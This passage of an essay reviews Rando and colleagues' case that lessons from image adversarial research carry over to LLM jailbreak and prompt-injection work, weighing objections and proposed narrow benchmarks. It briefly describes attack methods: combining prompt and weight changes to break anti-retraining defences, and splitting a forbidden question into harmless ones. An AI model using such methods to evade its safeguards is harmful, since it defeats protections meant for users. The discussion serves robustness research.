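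Some lessons from image research carried over to language models. One is that a defence needs to be tested with attacks designed specifically for it. By combining changes to the prompt with changes to the weights, researchers broke several methods meant to stop people from retraining a model for harmful uses. Another is to distrust a defence that only its designers have tested. Athalye and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a defence must also withstand attacks not yet developed, and the first evaluations of several language-model defences again proved too optimistic. Researchers could not carry over the fixed budget and universally accepted label that made it possible to settle such disputes about images.

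Rando and colleagues also answer four objections to their view:

- **The field has finally turned to real problems.** On this view, slow progress is the price of giving up toy problems. The group agrees that attacks on real systems are worth demonstrating when the harm is clear, but says that such work can't replace exact problems for scientific purposes.
- **Jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial pictures.** A classifier must say "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others, while a model need only avoid certain answers altogether. The group replies that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. Some researchers try to recognise bad behaviour from a model's internal values, but similar detectors for adversarial pictures failed.
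- **Several imperfect safeguards may be enough.** The group accepts that layers of filters protect users. Its worry is that secret and complicated systems keep outsiders from finding the weaknesses that remain.
- **Newer models are harder to attack.** That may be true of typical attacks, the group says, but most models still give way to the strongest ones.

The reply about safeguards seems the least complete. Facebook's spam detector and the cars' memory suggest that a system can be much harder to attack than the model inside it, and a company that wants to protect its users has good reason to add safeguards even if researchers learn less. The reply about newer models is more convincing, because the image defences also looked strong until somebody attacked them properly.

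The group would like researchers to choose some narrow, formal problems again. They could, for example, limit jailbreaks to a short piece of text of fixed length placed before the request. This would restore a limit on the attacker but not a clear way to label the result. In prompt injection, some test environments already check the result directly, such as whether the model sent an email that its user never asked for, but the attacker may still write anything. A test that combined such a check with a limit on the injected text would come closest to CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It would also be open to the objection that Gilmer and colleagues raised about pictures, because no real attacker would have to respect the limit.
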